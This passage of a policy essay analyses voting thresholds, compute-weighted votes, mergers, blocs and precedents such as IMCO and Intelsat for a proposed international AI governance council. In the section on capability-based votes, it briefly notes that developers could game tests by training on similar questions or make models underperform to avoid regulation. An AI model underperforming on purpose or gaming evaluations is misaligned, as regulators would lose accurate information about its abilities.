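The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off. A strict threshold makes decisions harder to reach, because more states must agree, but it reduces the risk of exploitation, because fewer states can be outvoted. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) finds that the strictest rules usually cover money, security and changes to the treaty itself. Limits on AI training could count as a security matter, which would point to a strict rule, but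 they are also the decisions most likely to be urgent. One compromise is a threshold that falls if a decision is delayed, as Intelsat's did after 60 days.

### What happens when nothing passes

A veto protects the default, which is whatever happens if the council makes no decision. In Coleman's example, any farmer beside a stream can pollute the water without asking the other farmers, but stopping the pollution would probably take a majority vote.

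The effect of a veto depends on what an AI treaty allows by default. If developers may train any model until the council stops them, a member with a veto can keep development going. If the treaty bars large training runs until the council licenses them, that member can keep the runs from starting.

At a threshold of 90% in the four-member council, the United States and China each have a veto, and 4 of the 16 possible coalitions can win. If each member voted by coin toss, development would continue 75% of the time under the first treaty and stay barred 75% of the time under the second, even though the members, their votes and the threshold would be identical. A government that wants few restrictions should therefore welcome a high threshold under the first treaty and oppose it under the second.

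The same issue arises with temporary measures. China can end a six-month pause by voting against renewal if the pause lapses unless the council renews it, but can keep the pause in place if it lasts until the council votes to lift it. The expiry clause can matter more to China than several percentage points of voting weight.

Thresholds can also be lower than one half. Leech gives the example of a fire alarm, which any one person can set off. If any one of the five developers could trigger a short pause in a training run, 31 of the 32 possible coalitions would win. Each developer could start a pause alone, but withdrawing its support would prevent a pause in only one of the 31 winning cases, the one in which it was the only supporter. This rule would allow fast action, but a developer could abuse it by calling a pause just to slow down a competitor. Coleman lists false alarms among the nuisances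 that groups find hard to restrain.

### Double majorities and separate chambers

Instead of raising the threshold, a council can require a double majority, which needs both enough weight and enough members. In the EU Council, at least 55% of the states must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the population (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2012, *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*). However, a coalition missing no more than three states wins even if it represents less than 65% of the population.

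Suppose the four-member council required more than half of the votes and at least three of the four members. The United States would then need any two other members to pass a proposal, so four coalitions could win. The United States would have 40% of the power and each of the other members 20%. Applying the EU's 55% and 65% requirements without the exception would give the same result.

A plain threshold of 90% also lets four coalitions win, so the council's ability to act is 25% under both rules, but power is distributed very differently. At 90%, the United States and China share all of it, while with the member-count condition the EU and the rest of the world together have 40%. The United States keeps its veto under both rules. China loses the most from the member-count condition because it no longer has a veto, and its 15% of the votes gives it no more power than the EU has with 5%.

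Real double majorities also tend to favour the largest and smallest members over those in between. The largest benefit from the weight condition and the smallest from the count of members, while middle-sized members gain less from either. The draft EU constitution, for example, proposed a double majority of 13 of 25 states and 60% of the population. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, calculated that replacing the Nice Treaty's rules with this one would have raised Germany's Banzhaf index from 8.6% to 13.4% and lowered Spain's from 8.1% to 7.0%.

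Separate chambers divide the members into groups and require approval from each group, so a group with very little weight can still have a collective veto. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep seabed, uses this system in its Council. According to Forethought, a substantive decision generally needs two-thirds of the Council and a majority in each chamber.

The results depend heavily on which members are in each chamber. Suppose the four-member council puts the United States and China in one chamber and the EU and the rest of the world in the other, and a proposal needs more than half of the votes in each. The United States has 83% of the votes in the first chamber, so it controls that chamber alone. The two members of the second chamber have equal votes, so both must agree. A proposal therefore passes only if the United States, the EU and the rest of the world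 all support it, which gives each of them a third of the power and China none.

### Choosing the threshold to favour a member

Voting weights are often hard to change because they reflect something outside the voting rule, such as the size of an economy. Petróczy (2025) points out in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* that the threshold is usually not tied to anything outside the rule. In a council that weighted members by measured compute, negotiators could argue about how to measure compute, but they could set the threshold wherever they liked.

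*The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota*, by Zick, Skopalik and Elkind, shows that a member's Shapley–Shubik index is highest at the lowest threshold that gives it a veto. In the four-member council, that threshold is just above 85% for China and just above 95% for the EU and the rest of the world. The United States' index is highest at any threshold up to 75%, including a simple majority. The members would therefore have reason to disagree about the threshold even if they all accepted the weights.

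Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues show in *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games* that changing the threshold in a body with *n* members can multiply the largest member's absolute Banzhaf index by at most 2ⁿ⁻¹. The four-member council reaches this limit, since the American index is eight times as high under simple majority as under unanimity. There is no such general limit for the other members, because some thresholds may leave them with no power.

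They also give a quick test for whether any threshold would make a particular member powerless:

1. Line up the other members from the smallest weight to the largest.
2. Compare each one's weight with the combined weight of the tested member and everyone earlier in the line.
3. If any weight in the line is larger than that total, some threshold makes the tested member powerless.

xAI fails at the first step of the comparison, because the smallest of the others, Meta, has 16% to its 10%. At any threshold above 84% and up to 90%, the other four developers must all agree and do not need xAI. The other four pass the test, so no threshold could deprive any of them of all influence.

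For some sets of weights, no threshold gives every larger member more power than every smaller one. Zuckerman and colleagues prove that if each member has more votes than all the smaller ones combined, at least two members have equal power at every threshold. The four-member council would meet this condition if the EU had 4% and the rest of the world 6%.

*Manipulating the quota in weighted voting games* (2012) found in experiments that even a small change in the threshold can affect members' power. In the five-developer council, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI together have 67%, just enough for a two-thirds majority. If the treaty set the threshold at 68% instead, they would fall short. xAI's share of power would drop from 13.0% to 9.1%, while Anthropic's and Meta's would each rise from 13.0% to 18.2%.

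Changing the threshold can have less effect on members' power in larger bodies. In one of Zick and colleagues' examples, with 20 members whose weights varied widely, a middle-ranking member's power stayed close to its share of the votes at any threshold from about 25% to 75%. In another, with 20 members of similar weight, the second-largest member's power fluctuated a great deal as the threshold changed.

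Computational difficulty offers only limited protection against this kind of manipulation. Zuckerman and colleagues prove that, for large bodies with arbitrary weights, it is computationally very hard to work out which of two thresholds gives a member more power, even if the thresholds differ by a single vote. When the weights are small whole numbers, such as percentages, known algorithms solve the problem quickly.

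## Whose compute should count?

One example council gives its four states votes for the chips on their territory, whoever owns them. The other gives its five developers votes for the chips they use, wherever those are. A treaty could also give votes to the chips' owners. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. Counting by ownership would credit the United States, counting by location would credit Malaysia, and counting by use would credit China.

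### Owners, users and hosts

AI companies commonly rent compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Google, the largest owner, devotes about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI.

Counting compute by ownership instead of use would give Google most of the votes in the council of developers. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, Meta 2.3 million and xAI roughly 0.6 million. If Google and Meta took their labs' places, Google would have about 63% of the votes, Meta 29%, xAI 8%, and OpenAI and Anthropic almost none. Google would then decide every proposal under simple majority, whereas OpenAI has exactly as much power as Google DeepMind when the council counts use.

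Ownership is also hard to define. Epoch AI assigns it without applying strict legal criteria, and notes that outside investors own part of some xAI data centres. Long leases make it even harder to define. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun leasing data centres that partners will run for it, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

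Counting compute by use also leaves borderline cases. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its cloud customers, and OpenAI gets part of the revenue but does not control the chips. Epoch AI estimates that counting this kind of compute would add roughly 25% to OpenAI's total and a similar proportion to Anthropic's. If both increases were counted and the other three developers' totals stayed the same, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have almost exactly half of the votes. Whether they could pass a proposal by themselves would then depend on how the treaty counted a few thousand chips.

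Among states, the choice matters most to China, which has just over 5% of the world's AI compute by ownership but 10% to 15% by location. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes the smuggled and foreign-rented chips missing from the ownership figure, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14% of a world total of 20 million, with a range of 9% to 24%. A second ChinaTalk article also reached 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI workloads need, though its author acknowledges a good deal of guesswork.

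At a threshold of 90%, China would have a veto with 14% of the votes but not with 5%.

### What one rental does to the council

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic said the site has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI estimates its capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. With everything else at end-2025 levels, the deal would move about five percentage points of the developers' votes from xAI to Anthropic.

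| Developer | Votes before | Banzhaf index before | Votes after | Banzhaf index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30% | 28.6% | 30% | 38.5% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 28.6% | 27% | 23.1% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 14.3% | 22% | 23.1% |
| Meta | 16% | 14.3% | 16% | 7.7% |
| xAI | 10% | 14.3% | 5% | 7.7% |

Google DeepMind gains the most power, although its own compute hasn't changed. It can now pass a proposal with Anthropic alone, since together they have 52%, while OpenAI and Anthropic have only 49%. Google DeepMind can still win with Meta and xAI, with 51%, but OpenAI and the same two partners now fall short at 48%. Before the deal, Google DeepMind's three-point lead over OpenAI made no difference. Meta loses almost half of its share of power and ends up with the same share as xAI, which has less than a third as many votes.

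Moving less than three percentage points of compute from xAI to Anthropic changes nobody's power, and moving between three and six gives the results in the table. Above six points, any two of the three largest developers have a majority, so each has a third of the power and Meta and xAI have none. The actual deal also included part of a second data centre, Colossus 2, so the transfer could have exceeded six points.

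Moving the same 300,000 H100-equivalents already gives that last result with Epoch AI's newer medians. The deal would raise OpenAI's share of voting power from 28.6% to 33.3% instead of lowering it. But this depends on Google DeepMind and Anthropic being ahead of the other three by about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is far less than the uncertainty in any of the estimates.

A rental can also end. Under its original deal with SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The companies later expanded the deal, and by the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors' calculation in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), neither can give notice before January 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has also reserved the right to take the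 compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

If votes followed use, xAI could reduce a fellow member's votes by ending its lease, and could threaten to do so before an important vote. Google has similar leverage over Anthropic, since it is both a competitor and one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that its suppliers might put their own computing needs first. Google also rents compute from SpaceX, which makes more than half its money from renting compute to Google and Anthropic, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

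### The "largest ship-owning nations"

International law has dealt with a similar question about ships. The 1948 convention that founded the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization, created a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 states. At least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations", but the convention did not define the phrase.

When IMCO's Assembly first elected the committee, in January 1959, Liberia had the third-largest registered fleet of any member and Panama the eighth. Both had large fleets because foreign owners registered ships there. The Assembly voted on the candidates one at a time, in order of tonnage. It rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and gave seats to the states ranked ninth and tenth.

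The British delegate argued that ships "had really to belong" to a country for it to count as ship-owning, and that neither state could contribute much to safety at sea. But he did not want to check shareholders' nationality, which he considered too complicated. Norway later suggested taking the tonnage under a state's flag, subtracting foreign-owned ships, and adding ships that the state's nationals owned under other flags. The United States considered the eight seats automatic and objected to excluding two states that together had 15% of the world's active fleet.

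At Liberia's request, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion. In *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the court sided with Liberia and Panama by nine votes to five. The judges first rejected the argument that the Assembly could decide for itself which states were really ship-owning. The eight seats were meant to guarantee the states with the largest fleets control of the committee, and letting the Assembly choose freely would have made that guarantee worthless.

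The remaining options were registration and the nationality of the owners. The Court chose registration because it was "practical, certain and capable of easy application", whereas the people with a financial interest in every merchant ship would be hard to identify. IMCO already relied on registered tonnage elsewhere. The convention could take effect only once seven states with at least a million tons each had joined, and nobody had adjusted those figures for foreign ownership. Members with larger registered fleets also paid higher dues. The committee's safety rules would work only if the states with jurisdiction over most of the world's ships cooperated, and a ship's flag determines which state has jurisdiction over it.

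The Assembly accepted the opinion. In IMCO's *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion* (1961), it dissolved the committee and set up a new one that included Liberia, but kept the measures the old committee had taken. The member states later changed the rule through IMCO's *Amendment to the Convention on the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1965), under which the Assembly would elect eight committee members from the ten largest shipowning states and could pass over two of them. The amendment still did not define "shipowning".

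The Court's reasoning favours counting compute by location in a council of states. The state that hosts a data centre can inspect it, regulate it or cut off its power, much as a flag state can enforce safety rules on its ships. But location is not yet as easy to administer as a ship's flag, because the Assembly had a published, undisputed register of each country's tonnage and there is no equivalent for AI chips.

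Shipping also shows that easy registration can concentrate ships in a few registries. The six largest open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, had about 60% of the world's fleet in 2025, according to the International Chamber of Shipping (2025), an industry body. Moving a data centre is much harder than changing a ship's flag, but companies have more freedom over where to build new ones, and a government that wanted votes could attract them with cheap power and land.

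### Which chips, and how much each one counts

Once negotiators had chosen whether to count compute by owner, user or host, they would still have to decide how to measure it. H100-equivalents measure rated performance, which can differ greatly from what a chip does in practice. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports delays and mismatched chips when SpaceX tried to connect the site to its other data centres. According to the Miami Herald (2026), an internal memo put the utilisation of xAI's chips at only 11%. The same chips may be worth more to a company that can use them well. Rated performance is a cruder measure than actual computation, but it is harder to manipulate. If votes depended on actual computation, a developer could gain votes by running pointless calculations, and inspectors would have to monitor the chips continuously.

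A council concerned with dangerous new models might count only the compute that members use for training. Anthropic announced that Colossus 1 would provide more capacity for its paying subscribers, which means running finished models. If it used the site only for that, a training-only rule would give it no extra votes for the rental. But many chips can do both jobs, and a developer can switch them between the two. Meta's systems for recommending posts and advertisements also use large models of the same general type as those behind chatbots, so even an honest report would require judgement about which compute to count.

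The date at which a chip starts to count matters because total compute is growing quickly. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Google's total falls from about 5 million to 4 million with a three-month delay. Counting chips on delivery would favour the fastest-growing members and let a member buy votes with chips it had not yet installed. Counting only installed chips better reflects what members can do.

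Estimates of different companies' compute can also share the same errors. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, its figures for most of Nvidia's customers will all be too high, and correcting the error would change their shares less than their totals. Two companies' ranges can therefore overlap even when there is little doubt about which has more compute. This makes it easier to rank members that depend on the same supplier, but it helps less when one uses Nvidia's chips and another uses Google's.

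### Should capability count instead?

Compute is only a proxy for the ability to build powerful AI. Epoch AI notes that the five developers with the most compute do not necessarily have the best models, and that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download, are not far behind. A developer that finds a way to get the same results with half the computation has in effect doubled its chips, but its votes stay the same.

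Giving votes for measured capability would correct this, but it would create bigger problems. The members would have to agree on which abilities matter and how to combine them into one number. A model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at biology has no obvious percentage share of the world's AI capability. Developers could win votes by training their models on questions similar to those in the test, or avoid regulation by making their models underperform. Members would also have to replace the test often as models improved, and each time they could argue for the subjects in which their own models did best.

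It is also unclear who should get the votes for a capability that others can copy. A state or company that downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one has much the same model as the developer. Counting chips avoids this problem because a chip can be in only one place at a time.

Capability tests seem more useful for deciding which models need a licence or an inspection than for allocating votes. A bad test could still do harm when used that way, but it would not change who controls the council.

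### What can anyone check?

The published figures come from manufacturers' revenue, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, not from an international inspection system. They can give a reasonable idea of the rated capacity of a large, declared data centre, but they cannot show that a member has declared everything, and they give only limited evidence of who is using the chips and for what.

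Even an official disclosure can be ambiguous. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute assumes that the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity OpenAI reported covered only computing equipment. If that figure covered whole buildings, including cooling, the estimate could be up to 30% lower. If it were 30% lower, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would together have a majority without OpenAI.

Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) could trace fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents through indictments and press reports, less than a fifth of its upper estimate. To claim votes for these chips, China would have to admit having them, which would expose the smugglers' routes. The United States would probably refuse to recognise votes gained by breaking its export controls.

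If a company claims votes for chips it rents, the claim can be checked against the owner's records, which should show the same chips rented to that company. A treaty would need to require reports from both companies and count each chip only once. The reports would also need frequent updates, because rental deals can change. SpaceX's prospectus described payments from Anthropic of $1.25 billion a month, but by October Anthropic's filing showed a much larger deal. At full delivery, it will cost about $3.1 billion a month, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

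Members may overstate their compute if it brings votes, and hide it if it brings inspections or limits on training. In the council of developers, Anthropic could raise its share of power from 14.3% to 23.1% by overstating its compute by a little over a third, which is as much power as it would get by renting compute through the Colossus deal. Google DeepMind's share would also rise, to 38.5%. The false figure would be within Epoch AI's 90% range for Anthropic, so outside estimates might not expose it.

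Using the same declared figure for votes and obligations would give members less reason to lie in either direction, because overstating their compute would increase their obligations and understating it would reduce their votes. IMCO did something similar when it based both seats and dues on tonnage. But ordinary membership dues would hardly deter a company that pays billions of dollars a month for compute, so most of the deterrence would have to come from inspections and limits.

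This balance also fails when extra votes would not help a member. Under a simple majority rule, the United States has no reason to overstate its 75% share but may have reasons to hide some of its compute. If the other members reported honestly, the United States could leave almost two-thirds of its chips undeclared and still decide every proposal.

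## What happens when members merge, split or vote together?

If Anthropic and xAI merged, the new company would have 27% of the votes in the five-developer council, the same as OpenAI. Any two of the three largest members would then have a majority, so each would have a third of the power. Meta would still have 16% of the votes but no influence, because no group of members would need its votes to reach a majority. Meta would lose its influence in the same way if xAI rented enough of its compute to Anthropic.

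If any two of the three smaller developers merged, the third would have no power. If Google DeepMind took over xAI instead, OpenAI would lose the most power. Google DeepMind would have 40% of the votes and could pass a proposal with the support of any one other member. The other three members could pass a proposal without Google DeepMind only if they all agreed. Google DeepMind would have half of the power, and OpenAI's share would fall from 28.6% to 16.7%, the same as Anthropic's and Meta's.

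Members can also split. Suppose Meta joined the council as two affiliates that had 8% of the votes each and voted independently. Together they would keep Meta's 14.3% of the Banzhaf power, but Anthropic's share would rise to 21.4% and xAI's would fall to 7.1%. Either Google DeepMind or OpenAI could win with Anthropic and one affiliate, but not with xAI and one affiliate.

| Developer | Votes | Share of power now | If Anthropic and xAI merge | If Meta splits in two |
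|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 14.3% | 33.3% (with xAI) | 21.4% |
| Meta | 16% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% (7.1% each) |
| xAI | 10% | 14.3% | (with Anthropic) | 7.1% |

The absolute Banzhaf index, a member's chance of deciding the outcome, makes these results easier to understand. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) point out in *Annexations and Alliances* that when two members combine, the new member's absolute index is the sum of their old ones. Anthropic and xAI have 1/4 each, so the merged company would have 1/2. Google DeepMind and OpenAI would each keep their 1/2. The merged company's share of the total rises from 28.6% to 33.3% only because Meta's index falls to zero. Likewise, if Meta split, its 1/4 would become 1/8 for each affiliate.

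### Splitting to gain power

Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, study members that divide their votes among several identities to increase their total share of power. They prove that a split in two can at most double that share, whether measured by the Banzhaf or the Shapley–Shubik index. A split can also reduce a member's Shapley–Shubik index, by a factor of up to (*n* + 1)/2 in a body with *n* members, or 3 in a council of five. If two independent delegations each cast half of the American votes in the four-member council, the United States would no longer be a dictator under simple majority. Each delegation would have a third of the power, and China would have the other third.

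Whether a split helps can depend on the threshold. Dividing Meta's votes evenly would gain Meta nothing under simple majority, but would raise its combined share of voting power from 13.0% to 14.3% under a two-thirds threshold. Under unanimity, the EU could raise its share in the four-member council from 25% to 40% by entering as two members, because all five members would then have equal power. Neither split would make the member more likely to decide an outcome. The EU could already block any proposal, so a second veto would add nothing. The extra share would benefit the member if the council divided money or chips in proportion to the index, the kind of use that concerns Aziz and colleagues.

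The normalised index can mislead about takeovers too. In one example, a member with 6 of 16 votes takes over a member with one vote, and its share of power falls from 47.8% to 47.2%. Its absolute index rises from 33/64 to 34/64, but its share falls because the four remaining one-vote members each become twice as likely to decide the outcome.

Aziz and colleagues also prove that checking for a beneficial split, like comparing thresholds, can be computationally very hard in large bodies, but this difficulty offers little protection against splitting in practice. They generated random bodies with 5 to 24 members and tried every way of dividing one member's votes into two whole numbers. At least one split was beneficial in over 92.5% of the bodies by the Banzhaf index and over 95.5% by the Shapley–Shubik index. Most splits were harmful, but a member of a five-member council could check every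 option in moments.

### What an ownership rule can prevent

False identities are very hard to detect in anonymous online systems, but an AI council would know who its members were and could count all companies under common control as one member. This would stop Meta from entering two subsidiaries as separate members. If votes depended only on compute, however, subsidiaries that took orders from the same head office would gain no influence, because they would vote together with Meta's same 16% share.

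The rule on affiliates matters more when a proposal also needs support from a minimum number of members. Suppose a proposal needed more than half of the votes and the support of at least three members. Google DeepMind and OpenAI together have 57% of the votes but would need a third member. If Google DeepMind could join as two affiliates, the two companies could pass any proposal by themselves.

An ownership rule would not prevent a real merger, and it would give the merged company the combined votes. It also would not block a genuine split, in which different owners took control of the two halves of a company. Companies could avoid the rule by keeping their stakes just below the treaty's ownership threshold for control. The rule also would not cover influence that comes from a supply contract, a loan or a government's instructions.

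### When joining a bloc pays

Members can remain separate and still agree to vote the same way every time. They then need a rule for deciding how the bloc votes. Felsenthal and Machover show that a member's influence through the bloc is the product of two probabilities:

influence through the bloc = probability of deciding the bloc's vote × probability that the bloc decides the outcome

Joining a bloc increases a member's influence if its chance of deciding the bloc's vote, multiplied by the bloc's chance of deciding the outcome, is higher than the member's absolute index outside the bloc. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of six members with one vote each, where a proposal needs four votes. Each member has an absolute index of 5/16. If three of them form a bloc and settle its position by majority, each decides the bloc's vote half of the time, and the bloc decides the outcome 7/8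 of the time. Each bloc member's influence rises to 7/16, while each outsider's falls to 1/8.

A bloc of two never benefits both members. If they have an equal say, each gets half of their combined influence, so one can gain only if the other loses. If one decides for both, the other has no influence.

The three smaller developers would gain nothing from a bloc either. Together they would hold 43% of the votes and decide the outcome half of the time. If the bloc chose its position by majority, each member would decide that position half of the time, so each would decide the council's outcome 1/4 of the time, the same as now. The council's decisions would also stay the same, because when Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree, whichever side has two of the three smaller developers already wins.

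By the normalised index, the three members of the same bloc appear to lose power by joining together, because their combined share would fall from 42.9% to 33.3%. A similar comparison led to a dispute over the EU. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) noted in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* that forming a bloc would reduce the combined share of Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece from 32.2% to 24.7%. They asked why governments would form a bloc that would reduce their power.

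Felsenthal and Machover reply that governments should care about their absolute influence. The bloc of Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece would have an absolute index of 0.356, compared with 0.325 for the four states' separate indices added together. If any three of the four could decide the bloc's vote, each state would have 0.133. Italy has 0.113 on its own, Spain 0.093, and Portugal and Greece 0.059 each, so all four would gain. A larger total does not guarantee this. A bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have slightly more influence than the three have separately, but every internal voting rule would leave at least one of them worse off.

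When members form a bloc, they often gain voting power at the expense of those outside it. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) shows this for a committee of nine equal members. Under simple majority, each has a 27.3% chance of deciding the outcome. If three form a bloc, their chances rise to 39.1% each and the other six members' fall to 15.6%. Those six then have good reason to form blocs of their own, but if they form two more blocs of three, everyone's chance is 25%, lower than at the start. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each player leaves them all worse off. Gelman expects such blocs to be unstable, because some members can always gain by regrouping.

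Members that already agree gain less influence by forming a bloc, because the other members' votes usually decide what the bloc does, whichever way any one member votes. By Gelman's approximation, three members with equal votes all gain influence from a bloc if each is between about 21% and 79% likely to vote yes. Close allies may still get the results they want more often by voting together, even if they don't gain influence.

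### Allies, suppliers and governments

In the four-member council at a threshold of 85%, the United States needs the support of either China or both the EU and the rest of the world. The EU and the rest of the world could form a bloc, much as European governments negotiated jointly over Intelsat. If the bloc supported a proposal only when both approved, nothing would change. If either one's approval committed both, the United States would need only one of the other three members to approve. Its absolute index would rise from 5/8 to 7/8, and China's would fall from 3/8 to 1/8. The EU and the rest of the world would stay at 1/8 each, so forming the bloc would reduce China's power without increasing their own.

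A dependent ally can undo the effect of a higher threshold chosen to make the United States compromise. At an 80% threshold, the United States needs one partner, and the EU formally has as much power as China. But if the EU always voted with the United States, the two would have exactly the 80% required, and the United States would again decide every vote.

Hostility between members also changes their power. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) recalculates power in the UN Security Council when two members refuse to join the same coalition. If both are non-permanent members, each has about 1.5% of the power, compared with about 2.1% for the other non-permanent members. In the compute-weighted body, a similar quarrel between the United States and China would leave China unable to help pass any proposal, because the United States has a veto at every threshold.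 At an 85% threshold, the United States would then need both the EU and the rest of the world, so each of them would gain a veto.

The developers might depend on the companies that supply their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. If Google could make Anthropic vote with Google DeepMind, the two would have 47% of the votes and could win with any one of the others. OpenAI's absolute index would fall from 1/2 to 1/4, while Meta's and xAI's would stay at 1/4. If a single cloud provider could direct both OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind would lose half of its influence instead.

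A supplier does not necessarily control its customers' votes. Anthropic has several suppliers, which should weaken each one's influence over it. Developers with similar interests might vote the same way without pressure, so identical votes would not prove dependence on a supplier.

A government could have a wider effect. All five developers belong to American companies. If the US government could tell them how to vote on a security matter, the council would in effect have one member, however voting power was divided among the developers.

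### Do real members vote independently?

The Banzhaf index treats every vote as an independent coin toss. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption on election results. If every voter tossed a coin, the typical percentage margin would be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5, so four times as many voters would halve the margin.

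In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the states' margins hardly followed this pattern. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, and exponents for US legislative elections and European national elections were also closer to 0 than to −0.5. Gelman and colleagues attribute this to swings in opinion, since a recession or a scandal can move many voters in the same direction. When they removed the national swings and assigned congressional districts to states at random, the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that coin tosses would produce.

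This is strong evidence about large electorates, but it does not directly test how a handful of governments or companies would vote. They could still face common pressures. For example, a serious AI accident might make every developer more willing to accept limits.

In the five-developer council, Anthropic's influence can depend heavily on how often the other members agree. Its vote decides the outcome only when Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree and Meta and xAI also disagree. If all four vote by coin toss, this happens 25% of the time. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI agreed on nine proposals out of ten and the others still voted by coin toss, it would happen 5% of the time. If the two largest always disagreed, it would happen 50% of the time.

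Garrett and Tsebelis object that indices also leave out members' policy preferences, or include them in misleading ways, and cannot account for who controls the agenda. Suppose the developers are choosing how strictly to limit training, and their preferences run from strictest to loosest in this invented order: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. OpenAI has a majority with either the two members that want a stricter limit or the two that want a looser one, so its preferred limit would beat any alternative in a head-to-head vote. The Banzhaf index nevertheless gives it the same power as Google DeepMind. If only one developer could make proposals, it would have a further advantage that the index does not measure.

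### What each method can answer

Defenders reply that the indices measure the power the rules give each member and are not meant to predict votes. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), Felsenthal and Machover describe the Banzhaf index as depending only on the decision rule, not on what members want. That makes the index useful when negotiators do not know future members' preferences or expect them to change. Felsenthal and Machover add that analysts can model complicated procedures by combining simple voting bodies.

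The critics do not accept that ignorance justifies the standard assumptions. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis object to treating all outcomes as equally likely when designing institutions. Gelman and colleagues argue that a general rule should at least be right on average, and that treating all voters equally does not require treating every combination of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same odds and still let their votes be correlated. These objections are a good reason not to read too much into small differences between members' scores.

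*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which participants bargained with blocks of votes in online chat rooms, with most other political influences removed. Two standard indices reflected participants' power, while other indices and participants' shares of the votes did not. This supports the claim that voting rules matter in themselves, but it does not show how much they matter when members also have strong preferences.

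*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) used the voting history of Germany's Pirate Party, whose online system gave members different voting weights, to compare measured power with the predictions of several indices. Three indices that did not assume equal odds had squared prediction errors of 76.6, 227.8 and 232.0, so the choice of voting model made a large difference even among these.

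Some conclusions do not depend on how likely each combination of votes is. A member without swings, such as Meta after the merger between Anthropic and xAI, can never decide an outcome, and a member with a veto keeps it however the others vote. Negotiators can therefore use swings to check whether a weight, threshold or merger would create a powerless member or a veto. They should treat percentages such as 14.3% and 21.4% more cautiously, and recalculate them under different assumptions about which members vote alike.

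Predicting whether the council would pass a particular limit on training requires a model of members' preferences and of the procedure, including who may propose or amend. Such a model can also estimate how much the right to make proposals is worth. Napel and Widgrén's *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers* applies both such a model and a power index to one of the EU's legislative procedures and explains why their results differ. Neither method alone can establish whether the EU would always vote with the United States, which requires evidence about the alliance. If it did, China would lose all its influence at a threshold of 80%, according to the index.

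## How have votes tied to use or contribution worked in practice?

The closest precedent for a compute-weighted council is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. From 1964 its members voted in proportion to their expected use of the network, and from 1973 in proportion to their measured use. The United States began with well over half the votes, as it would in the four-member council. Other bodies have tied votes or seats to economic size, oil consumption, payments, technical skill and, in Bitcoin's case, computing power.

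### Intelsat's first rules

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and the money to build a satellite network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose an international network mainly to win a quick victory in the space race and to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to represent the country in the project.

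The US government first considered making a separate deal with each country. *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025) recounts that the European countries formed a coalition and insisted on an international organisation instead. The Europeans also considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The United States kept the UN and the developing countries out of the talks because it expected them to want one vote per nation. It also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe.

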